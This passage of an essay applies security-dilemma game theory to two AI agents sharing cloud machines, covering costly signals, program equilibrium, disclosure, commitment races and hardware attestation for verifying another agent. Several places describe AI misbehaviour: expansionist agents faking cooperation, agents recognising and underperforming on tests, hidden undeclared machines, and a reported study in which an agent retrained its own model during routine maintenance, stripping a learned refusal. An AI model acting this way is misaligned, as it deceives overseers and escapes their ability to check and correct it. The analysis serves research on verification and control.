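The formula for α compares the first round with the second round that A expects. If trust is 1/3, a first exchange as large as the planned second one is enough to stop an expansionist A from imitating. But if A knows that it will soon be able to gain twice as much from a strike, α is effectively 1/2 and A will imitate. B may not know about the growth that A expects, so it may think the test worked.

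B can also misjudge how patient A is. *A Question of Costliness* (Haynes 2019) models a receiver that knows neither whether the sender's goals are compatible with its own nor how much the sender cares about the future. The receiver therefore has difficulty telling how much the sender gave up to send a signal, and how far to believe it. In Kydd's game, if A values the second round w times as much as the first at equal stakes, an expansionist A won't imitate a defensive one when α is at least 2tw. Suppose trust (t) is 1/3 and B assumes that w is 0.5. B will think a first step of 0.5 is large enough to prevent imitation, because the limit would be 1/3. If A actually values both rounds equally, the limit is 2/3 and an expansionist A will imitate. An agent's patience may depend on things B can't see, such as a setting that the agent's developer can change or whether the developer plans to replace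 the agent soon.

States have faced this problem with rising powers. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) notes that China showed no significant sign of wanting to overturn the international order in the early 2000s. But even a hostile China would have cooperated then, because cooperation let it keep growing without provoking the United States to contain it, so American observers could learn little from its good behaviour. Only the greediest rising states act on their aims at once, and less greedy ones may wait until they are stronger.

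Yoder's later paper, *Hedging for Better Bets*, suggests a partial remedy. It finds that a declining state can reduce a rising state's incentive to fake cooperation by adopting limited containment whatever the rising state does. B could similarly always keep some machines out of A's reach. If this lowers an expansionist A's payoff for exploiting B in round two from 1 to 5/6, then at trust of 0.45, the smallest test on which it would not imitate an honest A falls from 0.9 to about 0.68, or from 90 machines to 68 in the lending example. But B's precautions would also apply to an honest A.

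Yoder also describes a riskier approach in which the declining state withdraws from a region and watches how the rising state uses its new freedom. B could stop guarding some machines that it could lose without serious harm. If A takes them, B has learned something about A's intentions. If A leaves them alone, it may be defensive, or it may have recognised the test.

Temporary cooperation can benefit a defensive agent even if its partner is secretly hostile. Haynes (2019), in *Useful ignorance*, points out that a rising state that hides hostile aims has to adopt policies that immediately benefit its rival. In the game, if an imitator deceives a defensive B, B gets α in round one and nothing in round two. If they had fought from the start, B would have got α/3 and then 1/3. B is therefore better off being deceived whenever α is above 1/2, as long as the final strike does it no more harm than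 the game assumes.

B may also not know which of its aims A's behaviour reflects. Yoder gives the example of the United States and Britain in the late nineteenth century. They had several disputes in the Western Hemisphere that mattered far more to the Americans than to the British, but once those were settled, their goals turned out to be largely compatible. Similarly, A might compete hard for machines at the end of every month without wanting to harm B's research.

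Uncertainty of this kind can also make signals more reliable. Haynes and Yoder, in *Offsetting Uncertainty*, consider cases in which a state does not know what the other side would count as cooperation. The state cannot tell which behaviour to fake, so it has little reason to do anything but pursue its real goals. B might therefore learn more about A by not announcing everything it watches for. But a defensive A would not know how to reassure B either, so B could state the terms of their exchanges openly without disclosing which of A's other habits it is watching.

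## Open code, disclosure and conditional commitments

So far B has had to infer A's intentions from what A buys, signals or does in a trial exchange. But A is software, so B could in principle read the program that decides A's actions. A could then make a *conditional commitment*, a binding promise to hold back if B is bound to hold back too. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* points out that people already make such commitments. Each party to a legal contract commits to honour it on condition that the other does, and shops promise to match competitors' prices. Programs can also make a commitment conditional on the text of the other party's program.

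### Two programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a game, played only once, in which each of two players submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program can read the other's text before it chooses a move. The two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by replacing only their own program.

Tennenholtz's main example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by striking, whatever the other does, but both do better if both hold back than if both strike. Two expansionist agents are in this position. With the same payoffs as before, each would get 2/3 if both held back, but if neither can read the other's program, both strike and each gets 1/3.

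Now suppose both submit this program:

*If the other program's text is identical to mine, hold back. Otherwise, strike.*

The texts match, so both hold back and get 2/3. If A submits anything else, even a version with one extra character, the texts no longer match and B strikes. A then gets 1/3 if its new program strikes and 0 if it holds back, so A is worse off either way. A can't get the payoff of 1 for exploiting B, because any program that would exploit B has a different text. The same is true of B.

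The argument also works for a defensive agent, which gets 1 by submitting the matching program and at most 1/3 otherwise. B therefore doesn't need to know A's type or trust A. This is a big advantage over trial exchanges, in which B had to risk nearly as much as in the main exchange to learn anything.

However, mutual striking is an equilibrium as well as peace, because if B's program always strikes, A can do no better than strike too. Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to hold its payoff down. For two expansionist agents, that minimum is 1/3. So in another equilibrium, B always holds back and A strikes a quarter of the time, which gives A 0.75 and B 0.5. The agents can't tell which of these equilibria to choose just by reading each other's programs.

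### When different developers write the programs

Exact matching is almost useless to agents whose developers work separately. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, notes that if one developer writes the program in C++ and another writes it in Python, the two programs will strike each other. Adding a comment to one program has the same effect, even though it doesn't change how the program runs.

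A program could instead look for a mathematical proof that the other program will hold back. The simplest version, FairBot, holds back if it finds such a proof and strikes if it doesn't. Two FairBots hold back against each other, as long as they can search through long enough proofs. This can seem wrong, since each is waiting for proof about the other, and when Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, all of them at first gave the wrong answer.

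The explanation is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Let P be the statement "FairBot holds back against FairBot". If a proof of P exists, FairBot will find it and hold back, which makes P true. So "if P is provable, then P is true" can be proved from FairBot's code. According to Löb's theorem, any logical system that can prove this can also prove P. A proof of P therefore exists, and both programs find it and hold back. Critch extended the theorem to programs that can only search for proofs up to a limited length, as any real program must.

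Proofs are much less practical for agents like A and B, which run on language models. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about a large neural network's output. They prefer programs that run the other program to see what it does.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a simple program of this kind. With a small probability ε it holds back without looking. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. Without ε, A would simulate B simulating A, and so on forever. If ε is 0.1, two such programs go through nine simulations on average before one holds back without looking, and each level above then copies that restraint. The cost is that A sometimes holds back against an agent that always strikes. An expansionist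 B that always strikes would get

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4,

which is still less than the 2/3 it would get by holding back. With these payoffs, striking doesn't pay as long as ε is at most 1/2.

Developers don't have to choose the same method. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld proved that three proof-based programs and the simulation-based one all cooperate with each other in the prisoner's dilemma if ε is small enough for the one with the strictest conditions for cooperating. The exact-matching program cooperates with none of the four.

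Simulation is harder with more than two agents. If A has to simulate both B and C, and each simulation has a 90% chance of starting two more, the number of simulations tends to keep growing. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go. They prove that without such a list, simulation-based programs cannot achieve everything that Tennenholtz's programs can. A cloud provider could publish the list.

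B would also need a working copy of A to simulate it, and A's developer is unlikely to give a competitor its model. The provider might run the simulations instead. All these results assume that the program B reads or runs is the one that controls A, which B would have to check separately.

### Language models that read and write strategies

Before language models, programs were bad at analysing each other. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament where programs could read their opponents' code, the top three programs ignored that code and played at random.

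Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) found in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* that language models read such programs fairly well. They gave models 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% when they scrambled all the names in the code. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

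If B misread 12% of defensive programs and 12% of expansionist ones, a favourable reading would raise its trust in A from 0.45 to about 0.86. That is probably optimistic, because the test programs came from a public library and nobody had written them to fool a language model. The question also covered only partners that always cooperate, so the result gives little evidence of how a program would respond to a false alarm.

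Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had a Chinese model, Kimi K2, write programs of its own over ten rounds. Before each new round, each agent could read its opponent's program from the previous one. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Only the last group often wrote programs designed to mislead, and they did not score much better than their opponents. In a simulation of how the three groups would spread through a population, both the cooperative and the deceptive agents could take over and persist in the prisoner's dilemma, but the plain score-maximisers displaced both in a more complicated game about collecting coins.

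Glass uses strategies written in ordinary English instead of code. In each round, one player either splits 60 units equally with another or keeps them all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' strategies and decides what the first player's strategy requires. Of nine strategies, "Mirror", which shares only with strategies that would share with it, scored highest with 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always keeping everything came last with 40.4. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 79 of the 81 decisions and Claude Fable 5 with 78, so the results don't depend much on which model reads the strategies.

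The outcome can still depend on which model interprets the strategies. When Mirror meets Mirror, each strategy does whatever the other does, so sharing and taking are both consistent with the text. Opus 4.6 chose sharing. A and B could publish identical, sincere promises of reciprocity and still fight if their models interpret them more suspiciously than Opus 4.6 did.

Glass also found that two well-meaning strategies can punish each other. "Cooperation coalition" takes from players that always share, because their generosity supports exploiters. "Chivalry" protects those players by taking from anyone who would exploit them. Both strategies share with ordinary cooperators and punish selfish players, but they take from each other. Glass calculates that populations built around either rule do almost equally well, differing by only 0.3%, so little is at stake in the conflict. Similarly, a defensive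 A and a defensive B might fight over how to treat a third agent that lends machines to everyone, including known attackers.

### What silence gives away

It might be enough for A to prove one fact to B, such as how many exploits it has that work against B's software, without B reading A's whole program. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that, under certain conditions, anyone who can prove such a fact will end up doing so.

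Suppose A has between zero and four exploits, B considers each number equally likely, and A wants B to think it has as few as possible. If A says nothing, B will assume the average, two, so A will prove its number if it has none or one. B then knows that a silent A has two, three or four and assumes three, so A will also prove its number if it has two. By the same reasoning, A will prove its number if it has three. In the end A stays silent only if it has four, and B can infer this from its silence. Economists call this *unravelling*.

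*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) reviews the cases where B cannot safely infer from A's silence that A is hiding something. Disclosure may have drawbacks for A, or B may not know whether A is able to disclose, so the silence could be innocent. A would also struggle to prove that it has no exploits, so B should not read too much into its silence on that point.

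Unravelling can also hurt an agent that has done nothing wrong. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker that doesn't know which makes a minor attack, and the defender gets a utility of 2. Suppose the defender then gains an AI adviser that can publicly prove its strength. If the defender is strong, the adviser proves it, the attacker stays away and the defender gets 3. If the defender is weak, the attacker can infer this from the adviser's silence and makes a major attack, which leaves the defender with −10. With the adviser, the defender gets −3.5 on average, compared with 2 when nobody could prove anything.

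Even a strong agent may have good reason not to disclose its strength. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe two countries on the verge of war, one of which does not know whether the other's army is strong. Inspectors could find out and prevent a war, but they would also discover a weak point in the other country's defences. Suppose the weak point is equally likely to be in either of two places, and a sneak attack gains 4 in the right place and loses 6 in the wrong one. An attack then loses 1 on average without an inspection but gains 4 after one. A strong country may therefore refuse inspection and end up in a war that inspection would have prevented. A has the same problem with its hidden backups.

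In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, *conditional disclosure*, the strong country reveals everything, but only to a country that has already bound itself not to exploit the weak point. In their model, each player chooses a device that discloses its private information only to players with the agreed devices, and that punishes anyone else without revealing anything to them. They prove that this can support any efficient outcome that leaves each player at least as well off as it would be if the others punished it. They also give a version, based on simulation, that doesn't require identical devices. The approach requires more transparency and commitment than they considered achievable for the systems of the time.

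A and B could also each put a copy of itself in a sealed environment, let the copies examine each other, and allow out only the information needed for a deal. That might be a single yes or no on whether A's reserve has any tools that work against B. The answer would have to be very short, because a copy that could send a long report could also send the location of the backups. The provider would then delete both copies.

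Disclosure might also weaken A's bargaining position. If B learns exactly how much A would give up to avoid a fight, B can demand all of it. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases like this and finds that simply being able to disclose evidence can leave a party worse off in some equilibria.

### A defender with a known adviser

Information can also hurt the agent that receives it. Mattsson and colleagues show this with a second example, in which the world is in one of two equally likely states. The defender can guess the state or decline to guess, and the attacker chooses between two attacks, L and R. In each cell, the defender's payoff comes first.

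| | Attacker chooses L | Attacker chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender guesses correctly** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Defender declines to guess** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Defender guesses wrongly** | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without help, the defender guesses right half the time, so guessing has an expected payoff of −4 against L and −3 against R. The defender therefore declines to guess, the attacker's best reply is R, and the defender gets 3.

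Now suppose an AI adviser knows the state and can tell the defender privately, and the attacker knows this. A correct guess is worth 1 more to the defender than declining, whichever attack it faces, so the adviser will always reveal the state. The attacker therefore expects a correct guess and switches to L, which leaves the defender with 2 instead of 3. The attacker gets 1 in both cases.

The adviser harms the defender because the attacker knows about it. If the adviser were secret, the attacker would still choose R and the defender would get 4. If the defender could publicly bind itself to ignore the adviser, it would get 3 again. A could be in a similar position if it has a tool that monitors B's systems. B may choose a more harmful response because it knows about the tool, and A might do better by visibly giving the tool up.

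In the example, the attacker's aims are known and never change, and nobody is trying to work out whether anyone else is defensive, so it does not show that A would be unwise to reveal its intentions. Mattsson and colleagues also chose the payoffs only to prove that such games exist, so the example is not evidence of how often real agents would face one.

### Why capable agents might still fight

If future AI systems can inspect copies of each other and make binding promises, they might be expected to avoid any fight that both would regret. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of a 2022 series written with Martin and DiGiovanni, explains why this may not happen. (An AGI is an AI with general abilities at least equal to a human's.)

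Agents that can't yet read each other might be able to design successors that can, but this takes time and effort. If A spends three months making itself easier to read while B spends them acquiring machines, A may end up at B's mercy. This early pressure might lead each to put off work that would make both safer.

Agents may also become able to start a destructive conflict before they can make peace by examining each other's inner workings or designing a trustworthy successor. This may already be true of A and B. Mythos Preview has completed a simulated attack on a whole network, while the programs in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments were Python scripts, which are far easier to read than the models that wrote them.

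Some limits may be permanent. An agent's willingness to fight could depend on so many things that others could learn it only by running computationally intensive simulations of the agent in many situations. They might also be unable to verify that it had disclosed everything. Clifton's example involves whole AI civilisations in the far future, so the problem is less urgent for two agents running in a cloud.

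Improving these abilities a little could make conflict worse. Agents that become better at making credible commitments may use this ability to make more threats. Training could also make agents more willing to fight. A developer that selects agents for how well they do relative to their opponents may favour those that will accept a loss to inflict a larger one on an opponent.

### Commitment races

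Clifton's remaining reason is that two agents may commit to incompatible demands before either knows what the other has committed to. This would apply even if both agents were fully transparent and could make perfectly binding commitments.

Suppose 100 machines are free, and A and B each either demand 60 or agree to take what the other leaves. If both are flexible, they get 50 each. If only one demands 60, the other gets 40. If both do, they fight and get nothing. Let p be the probability that the other agent is flexible. Demanding 60 gets an agent 60p machines on average, and being flexible gets it 40 + 10p, so it should demand 60 if p is above 0.8. If each thinks there is an 85% chance that the other will be flexible, both will demand 60 and fight, even though each made the right choice given what it believed.

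An agent does better if it commits first and proves it. If B learns that A can't back down from demanding 60, B's best choice is to accept 40. This gives each agent a reason to commit as early as possible, before it has learned much about the other. Researchers call the result a *commitment race*. Readable programs can make the race worse, because A gains nothing from committing early unless B can see the commitment. B might even do better by not reading A's program until it has made a commitment of its own.

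One remedy is to make the commitments more flexible. A research agenda from the Effective Altruism Foundation suggests that an agent could commit to fighting only if the other refuses a particular split. To choose the split, the agents first estimate what they would get without one. In one equilibrium of this game, each demands 60 with probability 0.2, so they fight 4% of the time and get 48 each on average. Both would therefore do better by firmly committing to 50 each. But both would also prefer a split of 51 and 49 to the equilibrium, so the plan can fail if they disagree about what is fair. Clifton suggests that if two commitments turn out to be incompatible, the agents could fall back on another bargaining procedure that both agreed to in advance.

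### Making failure less costly

*Safe Pareto improvements*, an idea from Oesterheld and Conitzer, are meant to reduce the damage if bargaining fails. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is "safe" if this is true however the parties would have bargained, so nobody has to predict how the negotiations will go.

For example, A and B could agree that if both demand 60, each will take 15 machines instead of fighting, and the provider will keep the other 70 for the month. Both prefer this to a fight that leaves them with nothing.

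However, the agreement only helps if it doesn't change how the agents bargain. If failure is worth 15 instead of 0, demanding 60 becomes the better choice once p is above about 0.71. In equilibrium, each agent then demands 60 about 29% of the time and gets about 47.1 on average, which is less than the 48 it got when failure meant a fight. If they keep bargaining as though failure were still worth 0, each gets 48.6 on average, so they must be able to commit to bargaining that way.

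*Surrogate goals* apply the same idea to threats. An agent adopts an extra goal that its owner doesn't care about and responds to threats against that goal exactly as it would to threats against its owner's real interests. Clifton's example of something harmless to threaten is the simulation of clouds. A could treat an archive of worthless files as if it were its only backup. B could then put pressure on A by threatening the archive, and the wholesaler would lose nothing if B carried out the threat.

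For this to work, B must believe that A cares about the archive, and threatening it must be slightly easier for B than threatening the real backups. A must also give in to threats about as often as before, or B will have reason to go back to its original target. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda also raises the problem that A might then want a second surrogate to protect the first. If each surrogate has to be a more attractive target than the last, A could give up much more than with only one.

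## Checking another developer's agent

A's developer could show B a peaceful program and then run a different one. Before B can rely on A's code, or on A's promises about its machines, it has to check four claims:

1. **Identity.** A runs the model and instructions that its developer says it runs.
2. **Behaviour.** A system with that model and those instructions tends to leave others alone.
3. **Declared resources.** A uses the machines, money and access on its list as it says it does.
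4. **Nothing undeclared.** A has no resources that are missing from the list.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose a similar scheme in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* for states that want to check each other's large AI projects. They point out that a cheat will lie wherever it is least likely to get caught. If B would notice a false statement about A's identity 95% of the time but a hidden machine only 10% of the time, B's chance of catching a sensible cheat is about 10%.

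### How attestation works

*Attestation* is cryptographic evidence from hardware about which software it is running. It addresses the claim about identity, and it has three steps.

1. **Measurement.** When the machine starts, code built into the chip computes a fingerprint of the next piece of software before running it. That software does the same for the piece after it, and so on up to the agent. The fingerprint is a short string that becomes completely different if a single character of the software changes.
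2. **Signature.** B sends the machine a random number. The chip combines this number with the fingerprints and signs the result with a private key that A's owner cannot read or overwrite. Because the number is new each time, A cannot replay an answer from last month.
3. **Verification.** B uses the manufacturer's public key to confirm that a genuine chip produced the signature. It then compares the fingerprints with those of a version that B or an auditor has already examined.

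The signed message should also include a key that the measured software has just created and will use in all its dealings with B. Otherwise A could run a well-behaved program on one machine to answer B's questions while A acted from another machine.

A fingerprint needs to cover more than the model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model coupled to prompts, memory, tools and control logic. If A's developer gives the same model permission to delete other customers' files, B is dealing with a different agent. Memory is harder to fingerprint because it changes with every task. A and B might agree to fingerprint the rules for what A may store in memory and leave out the contents.

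B also has to trust the people who designed the chip, made it, wrote its built-in software and installed it, as well as whoever supplied the fingerprints for comparison. These protections have been broken before. Baker and colleagues mention that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for this kind of protection. Manufacturers usually cannot repair hardware flaws after they have made the chip.

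A and B are in a somewhat better position than two rival governments because a cloud provider owns the machines they run on, and A's developer can't easily open the provider's servers. But B then has to trust the provider too.

### Hardware that enforces a rule

Attestation does not stop A from loading something else an hour later, but *hardware-enabled guarantees* are meant to. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the "guarantee processor", which can read everything that goes in or out. This processor can sign claims about the work and, if the parties want, block work that breaks a rule. If somebody tampers with the enclosure, the device wipes its signing key and can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

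The parties can decide who may change the rules. Suppose one rule is that A's reserve may run only recovery software. The owners of A and B could require both their signatures for any change to it. A could not then drop the rule by itself, even after retraining, so this would be a much stronger commitment than a promise. It would cover only the machines that had the device.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect that high physical security and good checking software could take several years. Early versions might rely on locks, seals and cameras. Funding was still modest in early 2025. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for the design in 2024, with another $2–10 million expected for hardware mechanisms more broadly. ARIA, the British research agency that commissioned the proposal, also has a research programme on secure dealings between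 agents, called Scaling Trust, though this is better evidence of interest in the problem than that the technology is ready.

### Identity is not intent

B can learn from a matching fingerprint which files A is running, but not what A will do with them. Nobody can read a large model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) like a written plan, so B needs evidence from tests. Attestation makes tests more useful because an auditor can test one copy of A thoroughly, and B can then confirm that it is dealing with an identical copy.

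A pass should raise B's trust less when more expansionist agents would also pass. Suppose 95% of defensive agents pass and 60% of expansionist ones do. A pass then raises trust from 0.45 to 0.56. If expansionist agents can often recognise a test and 90% of them pass, trust rises only to 0.46. Making tests robust against developers who train models to underperform on them is a very difficult open problem, according to Petrie and colleagues. Keeping the questions secret helps a little, since a developer who knows them can train the model to pass.

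Even if A's attested prompt forbids it to harm other agents, that does not settle for B whether A's intentions are defensive. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) found that safety reminders and constraints in prompts gave agents "only superficial protection" against shifts in their own behaviour. An expansionist developer could also easily write the same prompt.

Sometimes attack and defence differ only in what happens outside the machine. Petrie and colleagues point out that hardware running a search for software flaws cannot detect whether the owner will repair or exploit them. B would do better to check where the results go. If the provider confirms that A's search tool can send its findings only to A's own repair software, B has less to fear from it, whatever A intends.

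### Sampling the declared machines

The provider's bills show how many machines A rents. To check what the machines are doing, Baker and colleagues suggest recording samples of the data passing between them or measuring their power use. If A says that 100 machines are planning deliveries but the work takes as long as it would on 80, something else may be using the other 20.

B does not have to check every machine. Suppose A declares several thousand and is misusing 5% of them. Each random check then has a 95% chance of landing on an innocent machine, so the chance that 60 checks find at least one misused machine is

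1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.954.

The size of the fleet hardly matters, as long as it is large. The share of misused machines matters a great deal.

| Share of machines misused | Chance that 60 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

If A has only 300 machines and misuses 15, 60 checks on different machines will find at least one of them about 97% of the time. If A misuses just one, the checks will find it 20% of the time. One machine may be enough for a break-in, so sampling provides much better evidence that A is not assembling a large force than that it is not attacking anyone. Baker and colleagues limit their own proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for months, partly because it is hard to distinguish small violations from noise by sampling.

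The example also assumes that a check on a misused machine always reveals the misuse. If it does so only half the time, 60 checks detect misuse in only 78% of cases. Checks that A can predict are even less effective, because A can load an innocent program in seconds. B should ask for records of randomly chosen periods of past activity, from logs that A cannot alter.

Checks can also wrongly implicate honest agents. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 60 checks have a 45% chance of producing at least one. An agent that treated every alarm as proof of bad faith would soon be in the spiral that the checks were meant to prevent. For ambiguous findings between states, Baker and colleagues list increasingly forceful responses, from a request for clarification to a focused investigation and then a temporary pause of the machines. B could follow the same sequence, and A could agree in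 advance to answer requests for clarification within an hour.

### Machines that nobody has declared

A's claim that it has nothing undeclared is the hardest of the four to check, because B can't find an unlisted machine by checking the ones on A's list, however many checks it runs. A can prove that it has a machine by letting B query it. But to prove that it has no others, A would have to account for every place where it might have rented one, including other clouds and accounts under other names. Attestation doesn't help, because B can't query a machine it doesn't know about.

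States can search for secret projects by tracking AI chips from the factory until their destruction, studying satellite images, examining suppliers' records and spying on each other. They can also encourage staff to report violations. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, according to Baker and colleagues, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. If each person who knew about a secret project had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94% with 287 people and 2% with two.

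An agent that can open accounts and rent machines by itself may need no human accomplices. Baker and colleagues expect automation to weaken this kind of check even for large developers. A's spending may be a better clue, because A would normally have to pay for extra machines. An auditor could compare A's spending with its declared rentals, and several cloud providers could compare their customer lists. Neither comparison would reveal machines that A had taken over without paying.

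Chips could be designed to slow down unless they regularly received a licence, which the issuer would grant only for declared work. This could make hidden machines less useful, but it would not affect the millions of chips already in use without such a lock.

B may not need proof that A has no hidden machines, because B is safe as long as A's total is at most R times B's, where R is the offence-defence balance. If B has 100 machines, A has declared 40 and R is 3, A would need more than 260 hidden machines to endanger B, so a search that could find only large reserves would be enough. If R is 1/2, eleven hidden machines would be too many, and no realistic search could rule them out. Better defences therefore make checking easier as well as making attack harder.

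Something similar happened with weapons treaties. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) notes that states did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had worked out how to check compliance, which took decades. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a system for checking compliance, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to seriously threaten their security.

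### What an inspection gives away

Inspectors who confirmed that A's reserve is only for outages would also learn where the backups are, which programs restore them and how long a recovery takes.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that leaks of this kind are the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state. If no level of monitoring does both, the states keep arming even though each would prefer a deal.

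Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more hopeful about one case, an agreement between states not to build superintelligence. They treat the race to build it as a stag hunt, which they call a "trust dilemma". They think inspection could work without revealing much about anything else, because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would not be integrated with the rest of the economy. A's delivery planning has neither advantage, so it falls in the "dead zone" that Vaynman and Volpe describe.

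One partial remedy is to send a neutral inspector instead of B, who would have more reason to steal A's secrets. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses which of the agency's methods might suit AI. But neutral inspections may take longer to set up, and an international body lacks the intelligence services of a major state. Human inspectors would also remember what they saw. If the parties had a reliable enough AI auditor, they could use it instead and wipe its memory after each visit.

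The other main remedy is *confidential computing*, a feature of some chips that lets several parties run an agreed program on their combined data without seeing each other's part. A and B first examine the program. Each then supplies its encrypted data, and the chip runs the program and outputs only the signed result. Harack (2026) reports in *AI Verification* that the non-profit OpenMined, the AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated such an exchange. Harack thinks it could be applied at scale today.

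B needs this privacy as much as A does. To test whether A has an exploit for a particular flaw in B's software, B would have to describe the flaw, which it wouldn't want to reveal to a possible attacker. Under confidential computing, A would never see the question, and B would get only a yes or no answer.

However, B can still learn a lot by combining short answers. If A keeps its backups in one of 1,024 places, B can find them with ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions. The program therefore has to limit which questions B may ask and how often.

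Harack also considers current confidential computing good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, since a government with strong hacking skills might well break it. Harack and colleagues propose a more secure version, in which A's machines publish *cryptographic commitments*, short strings that fix what data A used without revealing it. Later, A supplies the data to a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected and jointly guard. The centre confirms that the data matches the commitments, runs the tests and releases only the results. This scheme would stop A from swapping in more innocent data afterwards, but both sides would first have to build and guard the centre.

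| Method | What B could check | Readiness in 2025–26 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing on existing chips | A's identity, and its results on agreed tests | Available on recent Nvidia chips and demonstrated in a pilot | A capable state could probably break it |
| Network recorders and power meters | Whether declared machines do the declared work | Needs new devices and methods of analysis | Too imprecise to find small violations |
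| Guarantee processors | A's identity and its obedience to fixed rules | Probably several years away | Covers only machines that have them |
| Neutral data centre | Tests on highly sensitive data | Needs a few years of serious work | Both sides must help to build and guard it |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any of the four claims | Usable now | An agent may have few human accomplices |

Researchers disagree about how soon the separate devices could be ready. Harack and colleagues think several months of focused effort might be enough to design, build and install some of them. Baker and colleagues point out that precise checks might need a sensor for every AI chip in every data centre, or millions of devices, and that nobody has fully solved how to tell from outside what a chip is doing. Their caution seems right for a treaty between states, since even Harack and colleagues judge that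 rules about data-centre computations can't be verified today, but could be after five years of serious effort. A and B need much less, because their shared provider could fit devices to a few racks and already has good records of who rents what.

### Why B has to keep checking

An agent can also change after it has passed every check, and its developer may not have planned the change. The AI security laboratory Irregular reported an example in September 2026 in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*. In the experiments, the same model ran both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The application was giving wrong answers, and the researchers asked the agent to fix this, without mentioning training. The agent traced the fault to the shared model, retrained it and installed the new version, which then also ran future copies of the agent.

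The laboratory reports that agents were more likely to propose retraining if they had the model's weights and training tools, and less likely if there was an obvious way to repair the application instead. They completed the whole update less reliably than they proposed it. The experiments show that an agent can replace its own model during routine maintenance, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. Irregular also showed that such retraining can remove a refusal the model had learned earlier.

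Retraining could cause a type shift, even if nobody intended to change the agent's aims. If A retrains itself on Monday night, Monday's test results no longer describe the agent that B meets on Tuesday. Attestation would show B that the model had changed, because the fingerprint would no longer match, but B would not know whether the change was harmless until somebody tested the new version.

How often B should check depends on how fast A could do damage. Nuclear inspectors decide how far apart inspections can safely be by using "breakout time", roughly how long a state would need to make a weapon. If A changed and then needed six hours to prepare an attack, one check at a random time each day would have only a one-in-four chance of falling within those six hours. Checking at least every six hours would always catch the change before the attack was ready.

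An agreement can sometimes hold even if cheating is detected only after the cheat has gained something. Petrie and colleagues use a simple model of an AI race between states to estimate when an agreement would hold. Detection must come early enough that a cheat has at most a 75% chance of winning. The states must also believe there is at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without an agreement, and must not value winning much more than 1.5 times as highly as the existing balance of power. A and B face no shared catastrophe of that kind, so they would probably need faster detection.

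Comparing fingerprints would reveal a new model, and software can repeat that check every few minutes, while a thorough test of behaviour may take days. A could submit each planned update for testing before installing it, and B could suspend their arrangements after any unannounced change until the tests were done. The provider could also deny A permission to overwrite its own model. Irregular recommends controlling whether an agent may modify a model at all and who approves the result.

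Frequent checks need not reveal much more about A than a single check if B asks the same question each time. If A's fingerprint is the same at noon as it was at eleven, B learns only that nothing has changed. But if B asks a new question every hour, it could find the backups by the end of the day.

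## Owners, laws and shared rules above the agents

The security dilemma assumes that there is no authority above the parties, a condition that theorists of international relations call anarchy. Fearon's gunslingers, for example, had no sheriff. Several parties could play the sheriff's role for A and B. The wholesaler gives orders to A and the drug company to B, the cloud provider can switch off either agent, and the two owners can sue each other.

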